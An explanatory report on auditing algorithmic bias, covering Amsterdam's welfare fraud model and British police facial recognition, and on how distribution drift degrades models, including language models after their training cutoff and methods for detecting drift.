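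The City of Amsterdam listed equal treatment among the pilot's advantages in its public register of algorithms, citing its bias analysis. From June to August 2023, the reweighted model screened every incoming application. This time, it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations mostly increased, but they were about as likely to find a problem as the caseworkers' investigations had been. The city shelved the project in late November 2023.

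The model flagged too many applicants, probably because it had learned from files in which more than half the applicants were worth investigating, which made its threshold too low for ordinary applicants. Raising the threshold would have helped. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The city had checked its weights against applications that were more than a year old, and the same weights could overcorrect if the applicants or the investigators' judgements had changed since. Chance may also have contributed, because three months of applications yield few wrong flags for some groups. The city couldn't tell whether caseworkers would have done better in those months, because the model had replaced them entirely.

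Privacy law barred the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' tests and returned only totals. The officials couldn't fully reproduce their own earlier results, but the differences didn't change the main findings.

### Facial recognition in British policing

British police compare pictures of unknown suspects, often from CCTV, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, reports in its *Summary* (2025) that these searches began in 2013, an upgrade followed in 2021, and forces now run about 25,000 a month with software from Cognitec.

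*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes tests of facial recognition software by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. The test pictures showed 401 volunteers, including actors, extras and police cadets, so the laboratory knew who was in each one. It searched for each volunteer among roughly 180,000 custody photographs. When the collection included another picture of the volunteer, the software ranked it first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

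The laboratory also searched with the volunteer's own picture removed, so any match was false. Whether the software returns a false match depends on the threshold, the minimum similarity score a photograph needs.

| Threshold | Correct person found, all groups | False match, all groups | White women | Asian women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
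| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 3.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 20.9% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 48.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

At a threshold of 0.80, false matches were about a hundred times as common for Black women as for White women. The difference is statistically significant, but the size of the ratio is uncertain. The rate for the 60 Black women has a standard error of 2.6 points, so it could plausibly be 5% or 15%, and the rate for the 82 White women seems to come from a single volunteer. There is no separate result for the 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity. The test pictures were generally clear and the test database held equal numbers of each group, so the percentages don't apply directly to CCTV images and the real database.

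A false match can harm the person whose custody photograph comes up, who is usually from the same demographic group as the person in the search picture. The laboratory calculated who would wrongly come up first, at a threshold of 0.70, if the people in the search pictures had the same demographic mix as people arrested. Asian men make up about 7% of those arrests but would be 27% of the wrong top candidates, while white men make up 69% of arrests and would be 29% of the wrong top candidates.

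The Home Office says that, at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. Based on the laboratory's figures, this setting appears to be a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are clear. The Home Office's summary says these differences arise "in a limited set of circumstances".

Officials knew about the bias long before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that Home Office tests in 2022 had found more false matches among women than men. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Sarah Jones (2026) said that the Home Office received the laboratory's first findings in March 2024, that ministers learned of the bias in October 2024 and that the final report arrived in April 2025. The report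 was published in December 2025. The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, which it called disappointing.

In the autumn of 2024, police chiefs raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. They lowered it again within weeks because forces complained of losing leads. Police documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey show that the higher threshold cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. The lost matches included both wrong and right candidates, so the drop doesn't show how many real suspects the police lost.

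After publication, the Home Office said that trained staff check every match and that police had reissued their guidance, and it asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to investigate. It had also bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. The police had been using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when 5.9 was current, and Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions had much less bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

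In January 2026, Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer of South Asian descent, for a burglary 100 miles from his home after a false facial recognition match. They held him for ten hours. Biometric Update's *London testing facial recognition app for police as another false match surfaces* reports that, according to Choudhury, police conceded the arrest may have resulted from bias in the technology. The force denies that the arrest was unlawful. One false match isn't enough to tell whether bias was responsible, because the software makes mistakes with every group.

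In November 2026, HMICFRS inspectors reported that they couldn't establish whether the bias had contributed to wrongful arrests, and that investigators didn't always look for other evidence before acting on a match, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. The same month, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promised legislation and an independent oversight body. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* says the replacement algorithm, once expected in 2026, was by then due in 2027.

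### Does auditing remove bias or move it?

There is a strong case for auditing when the alternative is not checking at all. A success rate of 3,510 out of 3,513 did not show what happened to Black women when the right person was missing from the database. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its own model for bias. Amsterdam did both, and stopped its system after a three-month pilot.

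But a correction can also shift the inequality from false matches to missed ones. At a threshold of 0.90, the police software made no false matches in the laboratory's test, but it found the right person in 98% of searches with Asian volunteers, 91% with White volunteers and 87% with Black volunteers. In theory, separate thresholds would work better. With a threshold of 0.85 for Black women and one between 0.75 and 0.80 for White women, both groups would have a false-match rate of around 1%, and the software would still find the right person in about 98% of searches. But the police would have to guess the ethnicity of an unknown person in a photograph and apply a different standard based on that guess.

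Some apparent successes also depend on the size of the test. The National Physical Laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups aren't statistically significant, and a smaller test makes this easier. At a setting of 0.85, the false-match rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White women, a difference too small to establish with 401 volunteers. The Home Office says the Idemia algorithm has settings with no significant variation between groups, and the National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested that algorithm on the same dataset. This is good evidence that no large differences remain at those settings, but weaker evidence about small ones.

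Amsterdam's reversal is the best reason to distrust a correction that has passed only a test on old data. Although one pilot doesn't show that corrections usually fail, it does show why an organisation should measure each group again after launch and leave a random share of cases to the old process for comparison. Each British police force must already audit 1% of its facial recognition records, but only 12 of the 43 forces in England and Wales had audited at least that share, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*.

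## What happens to a model when the world changes slowly?

Amsterdam checked its bias corrections against applications that were more than a year old, and the applicants may have changed before the pilot began. The harm from such drift depends on which part of the joint distribution has changed.

### Three kinds of drift

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each outcome for a given input, P(y | x), stays the same. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, an article on radiology, gives the example of a population whose average age rises. The hospital scans more 80-year-olds, but a given scan still indicates the same disease as before.

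In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. For example, an epidemic makes pneumonia more common, but pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray.

In concept drift, P(y | x) changes. If a hospital revises its diagnostic protocol, radiologists may start to report a faint shadow that they used to ignore, and the same image would then have a different correct answer.

Covariate shift is the least harmful of the three. A model that has learned the correct P(y | x) for every kind of patient stays correct for each kind when the mix of patients changes. Its average error can still change, as the lender's did when people with irregular earnings became more common. But real models are approximations, and they fit best where training cases were plentiful. Suppose the risk of a disease is flat until the age of 60 and then climbs steeply. A straight line fitted mostly to 40-year-olds will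 be nearly right for them and much too low for 80-year-olds. As the population ages, this existing error affects more of the model's predictions.

Concept drift makes even a perfect model wrong. If borrowers with a certain income and level of debt used to default 4% of the time and now default 8% of the time, a model that learned the old rate exactly will predict half the true risk.

Label shift also changes P(y | x), as the flu example showed, so the distinction between label shift and concept drift is partly a matter of naming. The separate name is useful because label shift is much easier to correct.

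The timing of a change affects which old records are useful for training. A population ages gradually, so last year's records are slightly better training data than those from five years ago. A new protocol takes effect on one day, after which all the earlier labels follow an outdated rule. Flu is seasonal, so in December the records from last winter may be more useful than those from this autumn. Gradual change is the easiest to miss. If an error rate climbs from 5% to 8% over three years, it rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point each month. Chance typically moves a rate measured on 1,000 cases by about 0.7 percentage points. Engineers use statistical tests called drift detectors to look for such changes.

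### The same test with fewer ill patients

A hospital might use a test with 90% sensitivity, meaning it raises an alarm for 90% of ill patients, and 90% specificity, meaning it raises no alarm for 90% of healthy ones. The hospital would test 1,000 patients when 10% of them are ill, and later another 1,000 when only 2% are.

| | 10% of patients ill | 2% of patients ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 20 |
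| Correct alarms | 90 | 18 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 50% | 16% |
| Share of all patients classified correctly | 90% | 90% |

The test has not changed, but a doctor who used to find disease in half of the patients it flagged now finds it in fewer than one in six. Overall accuracy is 90% in both periods, so a hospital that tracked only accuracy would not notice the problem.

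If a model gives probabilities, the hospital can correct them by multiplying each patient's odds of illness by the new odds in the population divided by the old odds:

(2/98) ÷ (10/90) ≈ 0.18.

A patient with a predicted risk of 50% has odds of 1 to 1, which become 0.18 to 1, or a risk of about 16%. This agrees with the table.

The hospital can estimate the new share of ill patients without waiting for diagnoses. If p is that share, the test raises an alarm for 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) of all patients, which is 18% in the first period and 11.6% in the second. Solving for p in the second period gives 2%. This calculation assumes that the test's sensitivity and specificity are still 90%. If a new scanner produced worse images and the test began to miss cases, the number of alarms would also fall, and the hospital would wrongly conclude that fewer patients were ill.

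### A limit on how wrong a model can become

Label shift has a neat correction because only one number changes. For drift in general, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the error of a model that gives yes-or-no answers. If h is the model and the algorithm chose it from some class of possible rules, then

error on new data ≤ error on old data + ½d + λ.

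The first term on the right is the ordinary error that a held-out test estimates.

The second is a distance between the old and new inputs that counts only the differences that could matter to the rules in the class. Any two rules disagree on some share of old cases and some share of new ones. The largest gap between those two shares, over all pairs of rules, is ½d. A developer can estimate this without knowing any outcomes, although the estimate adds a further term that shrinks as the samples grow. In practice, the developer trains a second model to tell old inputs from new ones. If that model does little better than guessing, the distance is probably small.

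The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error on old data and error on new data that any single rule in the class can achieve. A small λ means that some rule would have worked in both periods. If the inputs stay the same but their correct labels reverse, d is zero and λ is large, because no rule can suit both periods.

Suppose the lender's old error is 5%, ½d is 6 percentage points and λ is 4 percentage points. The new error is then at most 15%. This is the worst case, so the actual error could be far lower.

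On new data, h can be wrong only where the best shared rule is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often on new data than on old data, and on old data they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. So h's error on new data is at most its error on old data plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of the best shared rule's errors on old and new data.

Computing λ requires outcomes from the new period, and a lender may wait two years for those. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) showed that an assumption of covariate shift can't make up for the missing outcomes. One of its examples can be adapted to loans. Suppose every past applicant earned an odd number of thousands and repaid, while every new applicant earns an even number of thousands and defaults. This counts as covariate shift because no income occurs in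 both periods, so no income's link to repayment has changed. The two sets of incomes are so finely mixed that d is tiny for a lender choosing among simple income cutoffs, yet the rule that fits the past perfectly is wrong about nearly every new applicant.

Real borrowers don't behave like this, but the example shows what a guarantee would have to rule out. Without any outcomes from the new period, no algorithm can guarantee a good result if we assume only covariate shift and a small distance, or only covariate shift and a small λ.

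### Importance weighting

Importance weighting is the standard correction for covariate shift. It works like the reweighting of unrepresentative samples, with the new period's cases in place of the population. As *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) sets out, each case gets the weight

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x).

If P(y | x) hasn't changed, the weighted average of the old losses is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss on new data.

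When people with irregular earnings went from 10% of the lender's borrowers to 40%, its error rate rose to 11%. Applied to the old error rates of 23% and 3%, weights of 4 for their loans and 0.67 for everyone else's give the same figure:

0.1 × 4 × 23% + 0.9 × 0.67 × 3% ≈ 11%.

The lender can calculate this before any of the new loans finish.

The method breaks down when the old data contain very few cases like the new ones. Suppose 5 of the lender's 10,000 test loans went to food couriers, who now make up 10% of applicants. Each of those loans gets a weight of 200, so one wrong prediction among the five adds two percentage points to the estimated error. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns that a model trained with such weights can depend heavily on a few cases, or even one. The known guarantees require the average squared weight to be finite,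 and the paper notes that real data often violate this condition.

If the old data contains no couriers, the formula divides by zero. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) proposes comparing cases on learned features that look more alike in both periods, which restores some overlap. For the lender, this would mean treating couriers like some other group of borrowers without knowing whether they repay like that group. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) notes that concept drift is undefined outside the range of the old data. In this case, there is no old default rate for couriers to compare with the new one.

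Weighting can also be unnecessary. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) cites a distinction that the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira drew in 2000. Weights help when the model has the wrong form, like the straight line fitted to a risk that climbs after 60, because they make the line fit better at the ages that now matter. If the model can already follow the true curve, ordinary fitting uses the data better and weights mostly add noise. A common compromise is to soften the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1, but *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) argues that picking one power ignores the uncertainty about how much correction is right.

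The inputs alone aren't enough to answer that question. The impossibility paper describes pairs of problems that look identical to the learner, yet weighting greatly improves the model for one and ruins it for the other.

### Ageing in 32 datasets

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured how the quality of ordinary models changes over time. Their 32 datasets covered temperature and humidity in Basel, waiting times at four outpatient facilities, departure delays at 15 American airports and the prices of 11 stocks. They tried a penalised linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network on each dataset.

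The researchers simulated 20,000 model launches. Each time, they picked a random launch date, trained a model on data from the year before it, and tested the model on data from a random later time. They then divided the later mean squared error by the error at launch. A ratio of 1 means the error hasn't changed since launch, and a ratio of 2 means it has doubled.

Quality degraded in 91% of the 128 pairs of model and dataset. Some errors grew slowly, while others stayed flat for a year or more and then rose sharply. In some cases, the typical error hardly changed but the spread widened, so an average would have hidden the growing number of bad predictions. Other errors rose and fell in a yearly cycle, even in airport and hospital data with no visible seasons. Training a neural network on three months of weather data instead of a full year made this cycle stronger and its peaks higher.

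The choice of model mattered as much as the data. On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for a year and then deteriorated badly, while a linear regression stayed accurate. A company therefore can't tell whether its model is failing just from knowing that its data are drifting.

The experiment by Vela and colleagues shows that two models can react very differently to the same drift. They go further and call ageing a separate phenomenon that drift can trigger but not fully explain, which is hard to accept as stated. If the joint distribution stayed the same, a fixed model's expected error could not depend on how long ago it was trained. So if the error does change with age, the distribution must have changed too, even if a graph of the outcome didn't show it. Choosing launch dates at random doesn't remove drift either, because in a steadily drifting world, conditions on any two distant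 dates will differ.

The 91% figure also doesn't mean that nine in ten deployed models go bad. The paper gives no threshold for counting a pair as degraded, so the figure may include both slight and tenfold rises in error. The pairs aren't independent evidence, because the 15 airports share an industry and the 11 stocks share a market. All the models predicted quantities rather than classes. On the other hand, the researchers excluded datasets with abrupt changes and kept only models that predicted well at launch, so the conditions favoured the models.

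### Google Flu Trends

A well-known case of drift in a public system is Google's attempt, begun in 2008, to estimate flu levels in the United States from people's searches. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits that involve flu-like illness, but with a delay of one to two weeks. Google's estimates were available within about a day.

To build the system, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues compared 50 million common searches with past CDC figures and kept the 45 that together tracked those figures best (*Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, 2009). On held-out data from 2007 and 2008, the system's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

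In the spring of 2009, a new strain of flu caused a pandemic outside the usual season, and Google Flu Trends underestimated it. Google revised the model that autumn. The revised model later overestimated flu, and at the peak of the 2012–13 season its estimate was about twice the CDC's. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Projecting forward from the CDC's two-week-old figures would have been more accurate. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

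Lazer and colleagues suggest two causes for Google Flu Trends' errors. One is that with 50 million search terms and only 1,152 data points, some terms were bound to match flu by coincidence. Google had to remove searches about high school basketball, which also peaks in winter. A model that relies on the season will fail when flu arrives in spring.

The second cause is concept drift. In 2011 and 2012, Google changed its search service to suggest related searches and to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. These changes probably increased flu searches by people who didn't have it. Alarming news coverage may have had the same effect. The same number of searches then corresponded to less illness than before, but the model kept applying the old relation. Outsiders couldn't confirm how much each cause contributed, because Google never released the searches it used.

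Combining the estimates with the official CDC data still worked better than using either alone, because the CDC figures, although late, made it possible to repeatedly correct the model's relation between searches and illness. The system failed mainly because it went long periods without that correction.

### Language models after their training cutoff

A language model learns from text collected up to some date, its training cutoff. Afterwards, users ask about new people and products, which changes P(x). Some old questions also get new answers, which changes P(y | x). For example, the correct answer to "Who is the CEO of PayPal?" changed between February and March 2026.

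In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) studied three large collections of web text. For each collection, they trained a separate small language model on each year and tested it on every other year. Because some years are harder to predict than others, they subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year. The remaining loss grew steadily with the gap between the training and test years, and it grew faster when a model had to predict later text, as it does in deployment, than when it had to predict earlier text.

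Some of this reflects changes in how the data was collected rather than changes in the world. The sharpest yearly change in the mix of topics came in 2017, when Common Crawl, the archive behind all three collections, began to cover many more websites. The models were also very small by current standards, with 411 million parameters.

Larger models' knowledge fades differently from one subject to another. *TiEBe* (2025) tested models on notable world events and found that accuracy was fairly stable for 2015 to 2022, then dropped markedly for 2023 to 2025, in line with the models' cutoffs. But when Guan, Jin and colleagues tested models on 721 changes in clinical guidelines in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), accuracy was gradually lower for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. They suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in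 the training text because other writers have had less time to cite them. If so, a model's knowledge can be out of date years before its official cutoff.

A similar pattern appears in software. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 29 versions of three popular Python libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions. Accuracy was steady for functions that had never changed, but for the others it fell towards the latest releases, and closeness to the training cutoff didn't explain the decline. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that had changed. A programmer may not notice such mistakes, because code written for an old version often still runs.

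A model's score can fall over time even if the model hasn't become outdated, since each year's questions are different and may be harder. Thomas and colleagues found that two versions of GPT-5.6 were worse at predicting citations for more recent scientific papers, but better at answering questions about more recent news. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight leading models on 26 months of questions that a language model had written from research papers, and found no decline after the training cutoff. Older benchmarks had shown a decline, but it disappeared when a language model rephrased the questions. Part of the apparent decline may therefore come from models having memorised the wording of old test questions. Models do get worse after the cutoff on facts they can't work out, such as who runs a company.

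### What search and updates recover

Most chatbots can now search the web, which recovers much of the lost accuracy. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, gave 13 models difficult questions about fast-changing facts. The best model, GPT-5.4, answered 48.6% of them correctly without search and 70.1% with it. The percentages imply that the test had only 144 questions, so small differences between models mean little, but all 13 were more accurate with search.

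Search quality varies widely. In *LiveNewsBench* (2026), which tests systems on recent news, accuracy ranged from 11% to 90%. OpenAI's search service for GPT-5.2 scored 90% and Anthropic's for Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40%, but the benchmark didn't control how much searching each could do.

A model with a search tool must first identify which questions require a search. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested five commercial models on news from two days in November 2025, after the models' knowledge cutoffs. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for at least 90% of these questions and for only 2 of 200 general-knowledge questions. With search, they answered 83% of the news questions correctly. Without search, the five models declined to answer 43% to 77% of the news questions and attempted the rest.

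A model may give an outdated answer even after searching. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that had changed since the models' cutoffs. With search, the models' accuracy at checking claims rose by 27 to 42 points. But in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna confirmed that Alex Chriss was PayPal's CEO, five months after Enrique Lores took over. It had run one search, received 18 results and opened none. Across the models, answers based only on the short previews in search results were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it.

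That comparison doesn't prove that opening pages helps, because models may skip them on some kinds of question. A direct experiment gives better evidence. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the relevant page itself, and none when the researchers put the page in its prompt. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, putting the page in the prompt only halved the errors, from 16 to 8.

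Conflicting sources cause further errors. Old pages stay online, and the newest page isn't always the right one, since it may cover only one country when the question is about the world. Hu and colleagues found that conflicting sources were the main remaining problem for the leading models, which often had all the necessary evidence but were misled by other material they had retrieved. In the medical tests by Guan and colleagues, adding research tools to GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 changed accuracy on current guidelines by between −3.2 and +5.6 points. In one case they examined, the model failed even though it had found the correct guideline among conflicting documents.

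Cipollone and colleagues found that adding documentation to the prompt raised scores on code by 10 to 20 points, although some of that gain may have come because the description showed which function the programmer wanted. Stating the required library version made no difference.

The other remedy is to switch to a newer model. GPT-5.5 had the smallest gap between its results on changed and unchanged functions in *LibEvoBench*. But new models also become outdated, and *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) cites earlier research in which newer models, although more capable, often declined faster on questions about the future. An organisation choosing between models should therefore give more weight to recent test results. Across 19 open models and 12 datasets, Thomas and colleagues predicted the next year's accuracy from the latest year's score alone, with an average error about a third smaller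 than when they used the average of all previous years.

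## Can drift be detected before it does harm?

A drift detector compares recent data with older data and raises an alarm when the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Some detectors use the model's errors, so they have to wait until the correct outcomes are known. Others use only the model's inputs or predictions. These can run the same day, but a change in either doesn't always mean the model has become less accurate.

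### Watching the error rate

A well-known detector of the first kind is the Drift Detection Method, or DDM, which João Gama and colleagues published in 2004. It processes outcomes one at a time as they arrive:

1. After i outcomes, compute the share of wrong predictions so far, pᵢ, and its standard error, sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i).
2. Whenever pᵢ + sᵢ reaches a new low, store the two values as p_min and s_min.
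3. If pᵢ + sᵢ climbs to p_min + 2s_min, issue a warning and start saving new cases.
4. If it climbs to p_min + 3s_min, declare drift, train a new model on the saved cases and restart the count.

Suppose the lender's model was wrong about 100 of its first 2,000 loans, or 5%. The standard error is 0.49 percentage points, so DDM issues a warning at 5.97% and signals drift at 6.46%. If the true error rate jumps to 10%, DDM issues the warning after about 220 more loans and signals drift after about 500. By then the model has made about 25 more mistakes than it would have at the old rate.

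If the jump comes after 20,000 loans instead of 2,000, the alarm takes about 1,300 loans to go off, because the long run of good results dilutes the bad ones. ADWIN, a 2007 algorithm by Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà, avoids this by keeping a window of recent results. Whenever the averages of an older and a newer part of the window differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part.

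In the earlier example, the error rate climbs from 5% to 8% over three years, with 1,000 outcomes a month. DDM takes about two years to raise an alarm, and by then the true rate has passed 7%.

These figures also apply only when outcomes arrive promptly, and the lender's don't. Medical outcomes often arrive sooner, but *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* noted in 2021 that medical researchers had not yet adopted this kind of running check, which economic forecasters had long used.

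### Comparing old and new inputs

When outcomes arrive late, an engineer can test whether new inputs plausibly came from the same distribution as old ones. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this for one input at a time. If the input is income, the test compares the shares of old and new applicants who earn less than each possible amount, and reports the largest gap. Suppose 40% of old applicants and 52% of new ones earn less than 25,000, and this gap of 12 percentage points is the largest. With 1,000 applicants in each group, chance produces a gap above 6 points only 5% of the time, so a 12-point gap is strong evidence of change. With 200 in each group, the threshold is about 14 points, and the same gap wouldn't be statistically significant.

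Testing inputs separately misses changes in how they go together. Suppose high earners used to have large debts and low earners small ones, and now it's the other way round. The overall spread of incomes and of debts could be exactly the same as before. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, can detect this because it compares whole applicants. It needs a measure of similarity between two cases, usually

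k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ),

which is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones. The constant σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The test then computes

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new).

If both groups come from the same distribution, an old case is on average as similar to a new case as to another old one, and the result is close to zero. To find out how large the result could be by chance, the engineer shuffles the "old" and "new" tags many times and recalculates it each time.

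A third method is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, as in the earlier estimate of the distance between two periods. The engineer trains it on half the cases and tests it on the rest. If half of 1,000 test cases are new and the classifier gets 540 right, the inputs have probably changed, because guessing would give a score that far from 500 only about 1% of the time.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these methods on handwritten digits and small photographs. They altered the data in ways such as adding noise to the images, rotating them or removing examples of one class. The table gives the share of these changes that each test detected at the 5% significance level.

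| Test | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on the model's output probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on compressed images | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier of old and new images | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method overall was also one of the simplest, since a deployed classifier already produces the probabilities it needs. But the size of the change mattered more than the choice of method. With 100 images, the best method detected 82% of the large changes but only 14% of the small ones, and even with 10,000 images it detected just 54% of the small ones.

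Some of the changes the tests detected were harmless. They found a difference between the official training and test sets of the handwritten digits, which researchers had treated as random samples of the same data. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, which doesn't affect how well a model recognizes them. To separate harmful changes from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues suggest taking the cases that the old-versus-new classifier most confidently identifies as new, having a person label them and checking the model's answers against those labels. This still requires some labeling, but far less than checking every case.

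### Drift that no input test can detect

All of these tests use either the inputs or a fixed model's predictions from those inputs. If P(x) stays the same, so does the distribution of the predictions, and the tests raise alarms only at their usual false-alarm rate, however much P(y | x) has changed.

For example, if borrowers' default rate doubles from 4% to 8% but this year's applications look just like last year's, no calculation on the applications can distinguish the two years, because the evidence is in repayments that haven't happened yet.

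Concept drift often comes with a change in the inputs. For example, a recession that makes borrowers riskier also lowers their incomes. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 publications (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), reports that engineers use shifts in inputs and predictions as a proxy for accuracy when outcomes are missing. This is reasonable as long as nobody treats the absence of a shift as proof that the model still works. The lender can also look at early outcomes, such as a missed first payment, although a borrower who misses one payment may still repay the loan.

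### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods go further and estimate the accuracy itself. The simplest uses the model's own confidence. If predictions made with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time, and likewise at every other level, then average confidence equals expected accuracy. For a batch with 600 predictions at 95% and 400 at 70%, the estimate is

0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%.

Models are often overconfident on unfamiliar data, which makes this estimate too high. Garg and colleagues proposed a correction in 2022. Suppose a model is right about 90% of old cases with known outcomes. The engineer finds the confidence level that the model exceeds on 90% of those cases, then checks how often it exceeds that level on new cases. If it does so on only 80% of them, the estimated accuracy is 80%. Other researchers train a second model to predict where the first will be wrong.

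These estimates miss the same kind of drift as the input tests do. If default rates double while applications stay the same, the lender's model gives the same probabilities as before, and its estimated accuracy doesn't change.

Drift detectors can also react to changes that don't matter. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested two public models on chest X-rays altered in 30 ways, including blur, rotation and changes in brightness. A drift test on the numbers inside each model, just before its final layer, raised an alarm for 97% of the changes, compared with 52% for a test on the outputs. The researchers then altered the internal numbers in six ways that mathematically couldn't affect any output. The internal test raised an alarm all six times, and the output test never did.

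The output test isn't better for every purpose. Shifts in the average predicted probability best estimated how much the probabilities had worsened, but an internal measure best estimated the loss of AUC. Both models ranked these X-rays poorly even before anyone altered them, so the exact percentages may not apply to a working hospital system. The six harmless alterations are stronger evidence, because the argument that they couldn't change a diagnosis doesn't depend on how good the models were.

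### False alarms and moving baselines

Suppose a company tests 200 inputs every day at the 1% significance level. Even if nothing ever changes, it should expect

200 × 1% = 2

false alarms a day, or about 730 a year. If the inputs are independent, 87% of days will have at least one. Engineers who investigate a few dozen of these and find nothing will probably stop looking.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each input gets a level of 0.005%. This reduces false alarms to about one every 100 days, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then needs about twice as many cases to detect a gap of the same size.

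Large companies have the opposite problem. With a million cases in each group, a gap of 0.3 percentage points is statistically significant, but it would rarely matter. Many teams therefore base alerts on the size of the change rather than its statistical significance. For example, an alert might trigger when an input's average moves by 0.2 standard deviations.

It then matters which data the team compares with. Suppose applicants' average income rises by 0.05 standard deviations a month and the monitor compares each month with the one before. The alarm never goes off, because 0.05 is less than 0.2. After two years, the average has moved by

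24 × 0.05 = 1.2

standard deviations. If incomes follow a bell curve, the typical applicant now earns as much as the top 12% did at launch. A monitor that compared each month with the launch data would have raised an alarm in the fifth month.

A fixed baseline causes false alarms in seasonal data. A hospital that launched a model in July would get one every winter. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier avoids most of these alarms and would still catch the rise in incomes, which is 0.6 standard deviations over a year.

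### Chest X-rays during the pandemic

COVID-19 provided a natural test of drift detection because hospitals know roughly when the change began. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examined 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. The researchers tracked the average AUC of a model that checks for 14 findings, alongside an MMD test that combined compressed images with the model's outputs.

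The AUC hardly changed during the first wave of COVID-19. The MMD test detected the virus's arrival and the end of that wave, but late both times.

These results are compatible because the images had changed, but the model could still rank patients on the findings it was built for. However, a stable average score across 14 findings doesn't show that a model is safe to use on patients with a new disease. A model that sorts X-rays into normal and abnormal might label X-rays showing the new disease as normal. The average can also hide changes in single findings. When the researchers artificially changed the mix of hospital sites, the average scores changed by less than 3%, while the scores for some individual findings changed more.

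Detecting drift took a lot of images. In a simulation that raised the proportion of men, the test never detected the change with 500 images. With 4,000, it detected the change only once the increase reached 40%. A large hospital may take that many X-rays in days, but a small one needs months. Sensitivity also varied in ways the researchers couldn't explain. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%.

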